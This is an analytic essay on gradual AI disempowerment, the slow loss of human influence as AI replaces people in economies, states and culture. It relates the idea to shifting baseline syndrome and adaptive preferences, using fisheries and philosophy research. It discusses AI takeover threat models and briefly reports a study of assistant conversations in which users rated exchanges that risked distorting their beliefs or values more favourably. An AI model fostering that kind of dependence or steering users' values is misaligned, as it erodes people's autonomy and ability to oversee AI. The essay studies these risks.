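# Shifting Baselines, Adaptive Preferences and the Recognition of Gradual AI Disempowerment

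## Gradual disempowerment and the problem of unnoticed loss

Gradual disempowerment is a slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence that could follow if artificial intelligence (AI) replaced people in economies, states and culture. Influence here means people's ability, alone or together, to change what happens to them and to the institutions they live under. In this scenario, companies, ministries and individuals each hand over tasks to AI for ordinary reasons, and the combined decisions leave people with little say. In the better-known scenario of an AI takeover, by contrast, one or more systems seize control fairly suddenly.

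*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, introduced the concept in January 2025. A version titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading meeting in the field. The idea had reached general news by October 2026, when CBS News's *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

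Gradual disempowerment is hard to judge as well as hard to stop because it is slow. People who lose influence over decades may not notice the loss, may notice it but not mind, or may come to prefer the result.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want. They think present economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned, though nothing guarantees it. People keep these systems aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems' dependence on human labour and thought also helps keep them aligned, without anyone intending it, because they stop working unless enough people are alive, trained and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate acts, and that people overlook it because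 nobody has ever lived without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Most production therefore depends on what people want, and those people earn their money by being useful to others. A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for pay and the customer has pay to spend.

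States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers, officials and a good deal of voluntary compliance, and even a dictator's police can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in treating this dependence as a main reason why states became more inclusive. The dependence is weaker in rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, which is that customs and beliefs spread through people, so a custom that ruined the communities practising it tended to disappear with them.

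AI could remove the need for people in all three systems. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. An AI that matches people across nearly all mental work would leave them few other jobs to move to. A firm that insists on human decisions then loses business to firms that use AI instead, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Fixing a problem in one system can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, it replaces the lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

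In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let gradual disempowerment continue unchecked. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out the feedback that would check it. Jedlička finds it implausible that societies would fail to reflect on what was happening to them, and expects movements, counter-movements and reversals, some of them set off by the mere expectation of advanced AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, so the means of resistance would weaken too.

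Many historical cases support Jedlička's general point that people contest new technology. But the resistance Jedlička describes starts with people who interpret a change as a threat. The objection is therefore strong against a version of the thesis in which living standards visibly collapse, but much weaker against one in which most people feel well looked after.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

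Kulveit and colleagues distinguish those two versions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until necessities became unaffordable, even in a nominally rich economy. A state that needed nobody's cooperation might treat its citizens as a nuisance to manage and govern them under laws too complex for them to understand.

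Relative disempowerment looks far more pleasant. People keep substantial wealth, perhaps through investments or a universal basic income, while their share in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. The economy grows rapidly and the usual statistics look excellent. Public services improve, and crime and petty corruption fall. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Protest loses its force because the state can predict and prevent it.

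The paper compares a possible future for human culture to the present position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, and ties between tribes have grown stronger, but these cultures are still marginal within the states that surround them. Human culture as a whole might also flourish but be marginal, with AI systems producing most of what people read, watch and hear.

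Absolute disempowerment is fairly easy to evaluate. Hungry people know that they are hungry, and almost any moral view counts mass deprivation as a disaster. Relative disempowerment is harder to evaluate because the usual evidence of harm is missing. Kulveit and colleagues are ambivalent about it. In the economic case, they call it an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never drops below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its choosing. In the cultural case, they write that the outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself" and that the danger is people's reduced ability to correct harmful trends later.

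### What to measure the loss against

A gradual loss of human influence is also hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues want indicators of that influence, such as the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, the proportion of popular content created by people, and the complexity of legislation. But they concede that for many social systems "we lack external reference points" for judging how well the system serves people. An indicator can show that AI systems make 80% of some class of decisions without showing whether that is a loss of influence or a sensible use of a tool. The paper lists distinguishing helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research problem.

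One obvious remedy is to fix the reference point at the start. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this for a single person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified notation its index is

D = V(alone) − E[V(advised)]

V(alone) is the value the person could have secured at the outset without any adviser. E[V(advised)] is the expected value of what follows when the person acts with the advice. Both terms use the values the person held at the beginning, so a later change in those values cannot hide a loss. The paper lists as a limitation that the index keeps comparing the person with their original self even though unaided skill decays with disuse. A baseline, the earlier state against which someone judges whether things have got better or worse, can mislead when it stays fixed as well as when it drifts.

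Kulveit and colleagues also admit, in a footnote, that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. The modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life would have struck many past societies as wrong or incomprehensible. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare.

That answer needs a standard of welfare that goes beyond what people in each culture want, and the footnote does not supply one. It is also in tension with the paper's own definition of alignment. If alignment means satisfying what people want, a system can become better aligned either by giving people what they want or by changing their wants to fit what it gives. An AI-dominated culture that made people content with little influence would count as well aligned. Two known tendencies push people toward such contentment even without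 manipulation: shifting baseline syndrome, in which people update their idea of normal to recent conditions, and adaptive preferences, which people form because better options were, or seemed, out of reach.

### Unnoticed, unregretted, endorsed, irreversible

Writers on the subject often treat several conditions as one. A loss is unnoticed when the people who suffer it do not know about it. For example, voters might not know that their representatives have come to rely on AI systems for the substance of legislation, because the ballot papers look the same, the parliament still sits, and nothing in the voters' daily lives reveals the change.

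People may also notice a loss and not regret it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) mentions the sailor's skill of finding a position by the stars, which satellite navigation has made unnecessary for most travellers. Someone can know that they lack this skill and feel no worse for it. The paper does not count losing it as disempowerment, because people without it can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

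Endorsement goes further than an absence of regret, because it means that people approve of their situation when asked. Sharma and colleagues found a small-scale example in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for the potential for situational disempowerment, in which a person has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not authentically theirs, or acts out of line with their values. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. A thumbs-up is weak endorsement, since it approves one exchange and not a way of life. Approval can also give way to regret, as it did for some users who sent messages Claude had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me".

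Whether a loss is irreversible does not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about it. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a hypothetical case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and reasonably expect to win. But the regime has AI technology that makes its rule permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. Everybody notices the loss and nearly everybody hates it, but people outside the inner circle don't realise that it cannot be undone.

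People may therefore regret a loss they cannot reverse, or endorse one they could easily reverse. Relative disempowerment is troubling mainly because it could be endorsed and irreversible at once, leaving nobody willing and able to undo it.

### Influence now and the chance of recovering it

How much influence people have at a given time is separate from whether they could get it back. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use H(t) for effective human influence at time t, on a notional scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and Q for the probability that people avoid permanently losing influence, given that a hazardous process is under way. Neither has an agreed method of measurement, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer H only as conceptual shorthand.

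People can have little influence over their institutions now and still have a good chance of recovering it. A country might let AI systems run its tax office, courts and power grid, but keep trained staff, readable records and a law that lets parliament take any of these back within a year. Its citizens would exercise little day-to-day influence over those institutions, but could probably regain it. A neighbouring country might delegate less but close its training colleges and let its records lapse. Its citizens would have more influence today, but a worse chance of recovering any they lost. Influence in this sense requires a practical ability to set important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, but not supervision of every action.

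As Sienicki and Sienicki insist, permanence needs separate evidence. A long period of dependence does not prove that dependence will last forever. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss they foresee "effectively irreversible", and some of the mechanisms they describe would make recovery harder. Firms and individuals may stop investing in human skills once they expect automation, even before it arrives. Countries that tried to withdraw would fall behind those that did not. These are plausible reasons for a low Q, but they do not show that recovery would be impossible.

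### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A catastrophe is an event or process that does very great harm. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of the good that humanity's future could have contained. Extinction is the clearest case, but the usual definitions also cover other outcomes. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form.

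"Permanent" need not mean that escape is impossible. Greaves describes a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown and argues that this small chance should not stop it from counting as an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where the value of each possible future is weighted by its probability.

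Permanent absolute disempowerment fits these definitions easily, but relative disempowerment is harder to place. Bostrom grades the severity of harms from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing", and reserves "crushing" for death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Prosperous people without influence may report no such fall. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had described the worst harms as those that radically reduce people's potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to", but people's aspirations can shrink. The 2013 paper also has a category of "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches an advanced state that is dismally and irremediably flawed. Bostrom acknowledges that placing a future in this category takes a value judgment. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about disempowerment, because someone has to decide which forms of influence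 matter and whose interests count.

The gradual disempowerment thesis thus leaves open two questions that no forecast about AI can settle. The first is whether a loss that nobody regrets can be a catastrophe. The second is who is entitled to judge: the people who live before the change, those who live after it, or somebody else.

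## How baselines shift within a life and between generations

People can only regret a loss they notice. To notice a slow one, they have to remember what things were like before, or learn it from someone who does. Most research on how people fail to notice slow losses comes from ecology. In a one-page essay published in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of fisheries researchers took the fish populations and mix of species from its own early experience as the starting point, and measured later change from there. By the time the next generation arrived, the stocks had shrunk, and the new researchers took the smaller stocks as their starting point. Pauly called this the "shifting baseline syndrome".

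*The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) cites a much earlier observation of the same pattern. In 1903 H. C. Dannevig, the Australian superintendent of fisheries investigations, reported that when fishers were asked whether the supply of Murray cod was the "same as before" or "falling off", their answers changed gradually and evenly from the younger fishers to the older ones.

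### Two kinds of amnesia

In 2009 Papworth and colleagues split the syndrome into two forms. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know about earlier conditions because they never experienced them and nobody told them. An example is a 20-year-old fisher who has never heard that large fish once lived close to shore. In personal amnesia, people who did experience the earlier conditions come to believe that the past was like the present, as when a 70-year-old who used to catch those fish now thinks the shallows were always poor. Both fishers are mistaken about the past, whereas people with adaptive preferences may remember it accurately but want less.

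Papworth and colleagues also set two conditions for diagnosing the syndrome. The environment must have changed, and researchers must check what people say against independent data. Without that check, the same interviews could have several explanations.

| Pattern | What independent records show | What people believe |
|---|---|---|
| Generational amnesia | A change | Older people know of it, while younger people take present conditions as normal |
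| Personal amnesia | A change | People who lived through it think the past was like the present |
| Change blindness | A change | People failed to detect some or all of it |
| Memory illusion | No change, or a different one | People recall a change that did not happen, or get its size or timing wrong |

*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) counts all four patterns as part of shifting baseline syndrome, while Papworth and colleagues treat change blindness and memory illusion as alternatives to it. The narrower definition is more helpful for judging a slow loss, because the two amnesias make people underestimate decline and a memory illusion can make them overestimate it.

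### Evidence from different generations

Researchers interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in an area of Mexico's Gulf of California where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Asked what had once been plentiful and was now depleted, the oldest fishers listed five times as many species and four times as many fishing sites as the youngest. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers appreciated that large species had ever been common, although people who remembered those times were still alive.

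These results fit generational amnesia, but they don't prove it. Someone who has fished for 50 years has seen more species decline than someone who has fished for five, and has had more chances to make a record catch. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if everyone's memory were perfect. The comparison also relies on old fishers' recollections, which might be exaggerated.

Thurstan, Buckley and colleagues, in *Setting the Record Straight*, tested such recollections in Queensland, Australia. Of about 250 fishers they interviewed, 74 could supply catch records for periods they had also described from memory. The researchers asked for the records only at the end of the interview, so that fishers couldn't check them before answering. Fishers recalled good and poor catches reasonably well, even after decades, but they overestimated typical catches. For the most recent year, their figures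 were about 11% above the average recorded catch, a difference that could be due to chance. The overestimate rose by about 0.65 percentage points for each year further back. At that rate, a fisher describing a typical day 30 years ago would overstate the catch by about 30%.

An error of that size could inflate a perceived decline, but it is far too small to explain a 25-fold difference in grouper catches. The grouper figures are also for best days, and good catches are the ones the Queensland fishers remembered well. The Queensland results are evidence against personal amnesia in that group, since fishers with personal amnesia would have remembered the past as more like the poorer present than it was.

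Papworth and colleagues found signs of personal amnesia in Yorkshire, England. They asked 50 people which birds were most common now and in the past, and compared the answers with 20 years of bird surveys. Of these people, 36% named the same three species for both periods. Older people named the common birds of the past more accurately than younger people did, as generational amnesia would predict. But the sample is small, and people who don't know which birds used to be common may just repeat their answer for the present.

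*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how perceptions of the environment varied with age or experience. Older people held higher baselines in 55 of the measures, meaning that they thought of better conditions as normal or reported more deterioration. Younger people held higher baselines in nine, and 13 were unclear or conflicting. Soga and Gaston report that older people held higher baselines in 86% of the clear cases, which is 71% of all 77 measures. The pattern was most consistent for depleted natural resources, mainly fish, where it appeared in 22 of 23 measures, compared with 24 of 42 for climate change.

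The size of the difference varied widely. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought water had become worse or scarcer was over 70% lower among younger generations than among older ones. Other studies found almost no difference.

Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance, because the studies were too different to combine in any other way. The studies averaged 2.0 out of 5 for quality. About 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in primary industries, so there is much less evidence about the general public. Fisheries researchers who found no effect of age may have left their results unpublished.

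A more serious problem with using the synthesis to test for forgetting is that its entry rules did not require independent records of environmental change, so a study could qualify without meeting the conditions that Papworth and colleagues set. Some studies asked people how much conditions had changed, and older people have more years to look back on. The synthesis is good evidence that younger people in many places start from lower baselines, but much weaker evidence about how far they are mistaken.

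### When knowledge gets passed on

Grandparents can prevent generational amnesia by describing what they saw, if their grandchildren believe them. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, Fernandes da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) looked for the syndrome in two rural communities in northeastern Brazil, one beside a degraded forest and the other beside a forest that a sugar company monitors and protects. They asked adults of all ages whether ten woody medicinal plants had become easier or harder to find since their childhood or first contact with the plant. The researchers had expected bigger differences between age groups beside the degraded forest, but perceptions were fairly stable across ages.

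They also mapped who had taught and learned the plants' medicinal uses. The network beside the protected forest looked more likely to withstand the loss of some of its members or plants. This may be because people who still use a plant have reason to talk about it. Two communities are too few to establish this, but the case shows that a degraded environment does not always produce the syndrome.

Written records can supply some of the knowledge of the past that elders provide. In eastern Australia, researchers used historical information to reconstruct snapper catches from up to 60 years before the official assessment began. Alleway and colleagues report that fisheries managers then set their model to start earlier and added the historical catch rates.

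But living in a place doesn't guarantee that people know how it has changed. Gao and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people in a recently built district of Harbin, in northeastern China, and compared their answers with measurements of habitat, water quality and fish. Direct contact with nature mostly did not give people an accurate picture, though longer visits and a real interest in local nature were associated with better understanding.

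The Harbin records also show that the apparent trend depends on the starting date. The local river had 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. Somebody who arrived in 2000 could truthfully say in 2020 that the number had nearly doubled, even though it was still about a fifth lower than the number somebody older might remember from the 1970s.

### A new normal within a few years

Baselines can also shift much faster than one generation replaces another. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how long unusual temperatures keep seeming unusual. They counted how many posts mentioned the weather in each county each week, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared those counts with how far local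 temperatures were from the 1981–1990 average for the same place and week.

People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season. But when a county had been through similar temperatures year after year, the extra posts dwindled. Unusually cold weeks stopped attracting extra comment after about five years of repetition, and unusually hot, humid weeks stopped even sooner, though the estimates for heat are less precise. From the results for cold weather, Moore and colleagues worked out what people seemed to be treating as normal:

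B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

B(y) is the baseline in year y, T(y−k) is the temperature k years earlier, and the weights w add up to 1. The baseline is a weighted average of the temperatures two to eight years earlier, and those from two to four years earlier matter most.

The researchers then applied this formula to climate projections with high greenhouse gas emissions. In these projections, the United States is much hotter by the end of the century than the fixed baseline of 1981–2010, but a typical year is only slightly warmer than expected under the moving baseline, and about a quarter of years feel cooler than expected.

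People stopped remarking on extreme temperatures even though the temperatures still worsened their mood. To test whether people had learned to cope, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

The study measures what people think is worth mentioning, not what they remember. A person might stop posting about hot Julys and still know that Julys used to be cooler, so the result doesn't show personal amnesia. It also covers only ordinary temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think storms, droughts, wildfires and floods may be harder to get used to. Still, it shows that public attention to a worsening condition can fade in a few years while the harm continues.

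### How a large loss can look small

To see how much these moving baselines can hide, suppose an index of human influence starts at 100 and falls by 2% a year for a century, with a new generation arriving every 25 years.

| Years elapsed | Index | Loss over the past 25 years | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| 50 | 36 | 40% | 64% |
| 75 | 22 | 40% | 78% |
| 100 | 13 | 40% | 87% |

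If each generation treats the level it starts with as normal, it sees a loss of about 40% and misses the total loss of 87% over four generations. In points on the original scale, the losses shrink from 40 in the first generation to 9 in the fourth, so somebody looking only at points might conclude that the problem was fading.

A person with a shorter memory sees even less of the decline. If people compare each year with the average of the previous five, the index is always about 6% below that baseline. If they give equal weight to the period from two to eight years ago, it is always about 10% below. The gap never widens, because the baseline falls at the same rate as the index. The current year therefore looks equally unremarkable whether people have most of their original influence or almost none.

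The example assumes that nobody passes on knowledge and that the decline is smooth. A 30% drop in one year would stand out against any of these baselines, at least for a while.

### Declines that people imagine

People also make the opposite mistake and see decline where there may be none. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) covers 177 survey questions that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morals were changing. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said morality had got worse. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results. Yet answers to questions about the present, such as whether the respondent had been treated with respect the day before, barely changed over the decades.

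Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two ordinary biases combine to produce the illusion. People hear a disproportionate amount about strangers behaving badly, which makes the present look bad, while the past looks good because bad memories fade, or lose their emotional force, faster than good ones. If this is right, the illusion should disappear for times before a person was born, because they have no memories of them. A study of 387 people found this pattern. Participants rated people as less kind and honest in 2021 than in the year the participant turned 20, and less so in that year than in the year the participant was born, but they saw no decline over the 40 years before their birth. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that this result makes their explanation plausible but does not show that these biases cause the illusion.

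Older participants reported more moral decline than younger ones, but only because they were describing a longer period. The decline they perceived per year was the same. Researchers often treat older people's reports of greater deterioration as evidence of shifting baselines, but here the same pattern appears when the deterioration may be imaginary. Age differences alone therefore can't show whether younger people have missed a real loss or older people have imagined one.

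*Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes the claim that morality has stayed level. Most of the polls that measure actual behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015, which is too short to test a belief about several decades. The post also suggests that the statistical method may hide real changes, and a simple calculation supports this. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% in roughly 50 years. If that fall was spread evenly, the year of the survey would explain less than 1% of the variation in individual answers, because people surveyed in the same year differ so much. Mastroianni and Gilbert treated effects this small as negligible.

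Astral Codex Ten offers another explanation for the widespread belief in decline: each generation judges by the standards of its youth. A person who learned in 1940 that morality meant churchgoing and chastity would be right to say that later decades did worse by those standards. On this account, people's baselines for values stay fixed while society changes. That is roughly the reverse of what happens with the weather, so people may keep a fixed baseline for some things and a moving one for others.

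Earlier baselines can also be wrong in ways that serve somebody's interests. Alleway and colleagues warn against "nostalgic pasts" and describe how colonisers used the idea of untouched nature to justify taking land that Indigenous people had looked after for thousands of years. A history of lost human influence could be wrong in a similar way if it started from a golden age of citizen power and left out everyone who could not vote at the time.

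### What carries over to human influence

Ecologists can compare memories with catch logs, bird counts and thermometer readings, but no agreed record of human influence exists. Kulveit and colleagues have proposed indicators, and Sienicki and Sienicki's scale is only notional, so researchers can't yet meet the conditions that Papworth and colleagues set. Suppose a survey in 2045 finds that people over 60 think citizens used to have more say in government, and people under 30 disagree. The older group might be remembering a real loss, or they might be perceiving a decline that didn't happen, as Mastroianni and Gilbert's respondents did. To tell which, researchers would need records from before any change, such as how often officials rejected an AI system's recommendation or how many decisions an ordinary court could overturn.

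People also learn about different kinds of influence in different ways. Employees find out directly whether their manager listens to them, but most people learn how much say citizens have over national policy from the news, which may be subject to the bias toward bad stories that Mastroianni and Gilbert describe. People may therefore overestimate a loss of political influence and overlook a loss of influence at work. Unlike a heatwave, a loss of influence may also cause no discomfort, in which case there would be no lasting bad mood for researchers to detect.

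If the invented index fell by 10% a year instead of 2%, it would reach 13 after about 19 years. Most adults would have lived through the whole decline, so generational amnesia could not hide much of it. The gap from the previous five years' average would be about 28% instead of 6%. In these respects, rapid disempowerment is easier to recognise than the slow kind, but only while the decline continues. If influence then settled at its new low level, the five-year average would catch up within five years and the gap would disappear.

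Institutions can lose their baselines faster than societies, because their staff turn over faster. Pauly was writing about generations of researchers, and a profession can replace most of its members well within a human lifetime. If a ministry hands its casework to AI and most of its officials leave within ten years, few of its staff will then know from experience how people used to decide the cases.

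Younger people may also start from different assumptions about machines. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, suggest that older adults meet AI with a more settled distinction between persons and machines, while younger people have known talking software since childhood. Younger people might then more readily accept that an AI system has a mind, and older people who change their view might find the change more unsettling. Pollak and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that needs research, and it concerns whether AI systems have minds, not how much influence people have. A further guess is that something similar could happen with influence if children grew up with AI systems drafting the laws and saw this as normal.

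## Adaptive preferences: wanting less because less is available

Some people know what they have lost and don't mind, because they have stopped wanting it. A person might remember that the town once settled its budget at public meetings, and that the meetings made a difference, and still have no wish to go to one. The memory is accurate, so a shifted baseline can't explain the indifference. The usual term for such wants, adaptive preferences, comes from the social theorist Jon Elster.

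### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach a bunch of grapes and declares them sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fox to argue against utilitarian theories that judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. Under such a theory, a fox that thinks the grapes are sour loses nothing by going without them. Elster objects that the fox's wants can hardly justify keeping the grapes from it when it thinks they are sour only because it expects never to get them.

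On this account, a preference is adaptive because of how it arose. The fox's desires shift toward what is available through a drive that works "behind his back", and he neither chooses nor notices the change. In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton raises two problems for utilitarians. The first is that if wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, and utilitarians would have no basis for recommending one policy over another. The second is that however well the fox adapts, he would have been better off with the grapes.

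The fable combines two different changes. The fox could come to believe, mistakenly, that ripe grapes are sour, or it could lose its taste for grapes, which involves no mistake. Citizens who lost influence could likewise come to believe that voting had never changed anything, or they could remember that it had and no longer care. Old election records might correct the false belief, but they would not restore the citizens' interest in voting.

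### Other ways to stop wanting something

A hypothetical official used to decide benefit claims and now relays an AI system's decisions. A year later, she says she doesn't want to decide claims. She could have come to say this in several ways.

| History | What happened | If she could have the old job back |
|---|---|---|
| Sour grapes | Her wish faded because it was hopeless, and she never noticed why | She would probably want it again |
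| Character planning | She judged the wish futile and trained herself out of it | She might decline, and could explain why |
| Learning | She tried counselling claimants instead and found it more rewarding | She would decline |
| Resignation | She still wants to decide claims but has given up hope | She would accept, once she believed the offer |

An official's preference is adaptive in Elster's sense only if it formed through sour grapes. Elster regards character planning, which the Stoics practised, as compatible with autonomy. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, finds that the two differ in their results, since only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. For example, an official who has drifted into indifference might still value responsibility everywhere else in her life.

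Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, thinks Elster draws the line between planning and blind adaptation too sharply. Most people get over a hopeless wish in some way that falls between the two, such as telling themselves to make the best of it or burning old photographs. Breakey calls this "Hellenistic adaptation", because Stoics and Epicureans agreed that happiness depends on having wants one can fulfil. He argues that most of it counts as autonomous. Elster was also sceptical about deliberate self-shaping, and used *Sour Grapes* to correct his enthusiasm, in an earlier book, for the idea that people can choose their own character.

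Resigned people still want what they wanted before, and they are unhappy even if they have stopped complaining. Breakey traces resignation to learned helplessness, in which people find that nothing they do improves their situation, and to learned worthlessness, in which they come to believe that their happiness doesn't count.

### Accepting deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried instead that a government may find no reason to change anything if it goes only by what deprived people ask for. Many of their examples are women in poor countries who accept less schooling, work or health care than men get and don't think it unjust.

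Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, describes severely malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their conditions, but after a government consciousness-raising programme they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy, and proposes a list of central capabilities, or real opportunities, for governments to secure. She acknowledges that this goes against many preferences women have about their own lives.

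Nussbaum doesn't object to all adaptation. She agrees that a child who wants to fly like a bird does well to give up the wish. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, points out that Nussbaum never defines "adaptive preference" and reconstructs a definition based on content. Under this definition, a preference is adaptive if it fails to recognise the value of something on Nussbaum's list. Nussbaum's examples suggest a narrower definition, which also requires that unjust deprivation caused the preference.

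In 2011, the philosopher Serene Khader defined a preference as adaptive if it is incompatible with the person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. She doesn't require the preference to have formed unconsciously, or the person ever to have wanted anything else.

Terlazzo objects that definitions of this kind can be disrespectful even when nobody is forced to do anything. A state that only offers opportunities still lets people live by their own convictions. But if it classes some of those convictions as defective, it refuses to recognise them as valuable, and Terlazzo thinks people are owed that recognition too.

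### Where the definitions disagree

Nussbaum describes a woman named Vasanti who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti thought the abuse was "painful and bad" but part of a woman's lot, and had no idea that it violated her rights.

Vasanti's preference is not adaptive by Elster's definition, because she never stopped wanting the beatings to end. Breakey classes her case as resignation. Her willingness to stay is adaptive by Khader's definition, because it was incompatible with her flourishing, formed in bad conditions and disappeared when she had somewhere else to go. If the child who gave up on flying lost the wish without noticing, that change is adaptive by Elster's definition but not by Khader's, because it harms nobody.

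Calling people's contentment under AI-run institutions adaptive could therefore mean that they stopped wanting influence because they couldn't have it, or that having little influence is bad for them. A study of how their wants changed might support the first claim. The second requires an argument that influence is part of living well, which no such study could supply.

### Contentment with disability and with retirement

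Many disabled people say they value being disabled, and sceptics often suspect that such statements express adaptive preferences. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes disagrees in *The Minority Body*. According to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Barnes holds that a disability can be good, bad or indifferent for a person, depending on what it is combined with. On the definition Barnes considers, a preference is adaptive if constraints on a person's options gave rise to it and its object is suboptimal. But disabled people's testimony should help to answer whether disability is suboptimal, and anyone who dismisses that testimony as adaptive has already assumed the answer.

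Arguments about AI can be circular in the same way. If most people in 2080 said they were glad to have little influence, calling their gladness adaptive would not show that they had lost anything worth having. Their testimony would also be limited, because people can truthfully say they value their lives without knowing whether a different life would have been better. People who became disabled as adults can compare life with and without their disability, but people born deaf and their hearing critics have each lived only one way.

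For a more ordinary case, suppose a retired woman of 70 wants her old job back, but no employer will hire her, and within a year she stops wanting it without noticing why. Her new preference is adaptive by Elster's definition, but not by Khader's if she has enough money, company and things to do. Few people would think her contentment needed correcting, which suggests that Elster's definition alone can't identify the preferences worth worrying about.

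Now suppose she is 40, AI does every job she could do, and the state pays her a comfortable income. Her wish to work might fade in the same way, leaving her just as content. The main difference is in other people's situation. A retired woman of 70 lives in a society that still depends on workers, who can strike or refuse orders. That power disappears if nobody works. Adapting could be harmless to each person individually, even as everyone together lost influence. People can easily miss this loss if they use a definition that covers only one person's preferences at a time.

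### Whether adapted wants deserve less weight

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational to follow. Ordinary tastes and ambitions also depend on what has been open to people, and nobody disregards them for that reason. By Bruckner's test, which Breakey quotes, an adaptive preference is rational if the person who has it "would endorse it upon reflection". The person need not have acquired the preference autonomously, as long as they could autonomously keep it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her into relentless tennis practice as a child in the hope of making a fortune. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would still harm her.

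The difficulty with using reflective endorsement as a test is that people reflect with the values they have at the time, so someone whose values had all adapted together could pass easily. Bruckner concedes that reflective endorsement needs a fuller account, since people can endorse irrational preferences, and requiring them to know everything about the alternatives would be too demanding.

Breakey also argues that an adaptive preference gives the person who holds it a good reason to act, and that others should respect it when asking for that person's consent, but that it is a poor reason for deciding what opportunities other people get. A woman whom society bars from paid work may sensibly stop wanting a career, but she would be wrong to conclude that careers are bad for her daughters. By the same reasoning, adults who had adapted to AI-run government could accept it for themselves, but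 their contentment would not justify denying their children a choice.

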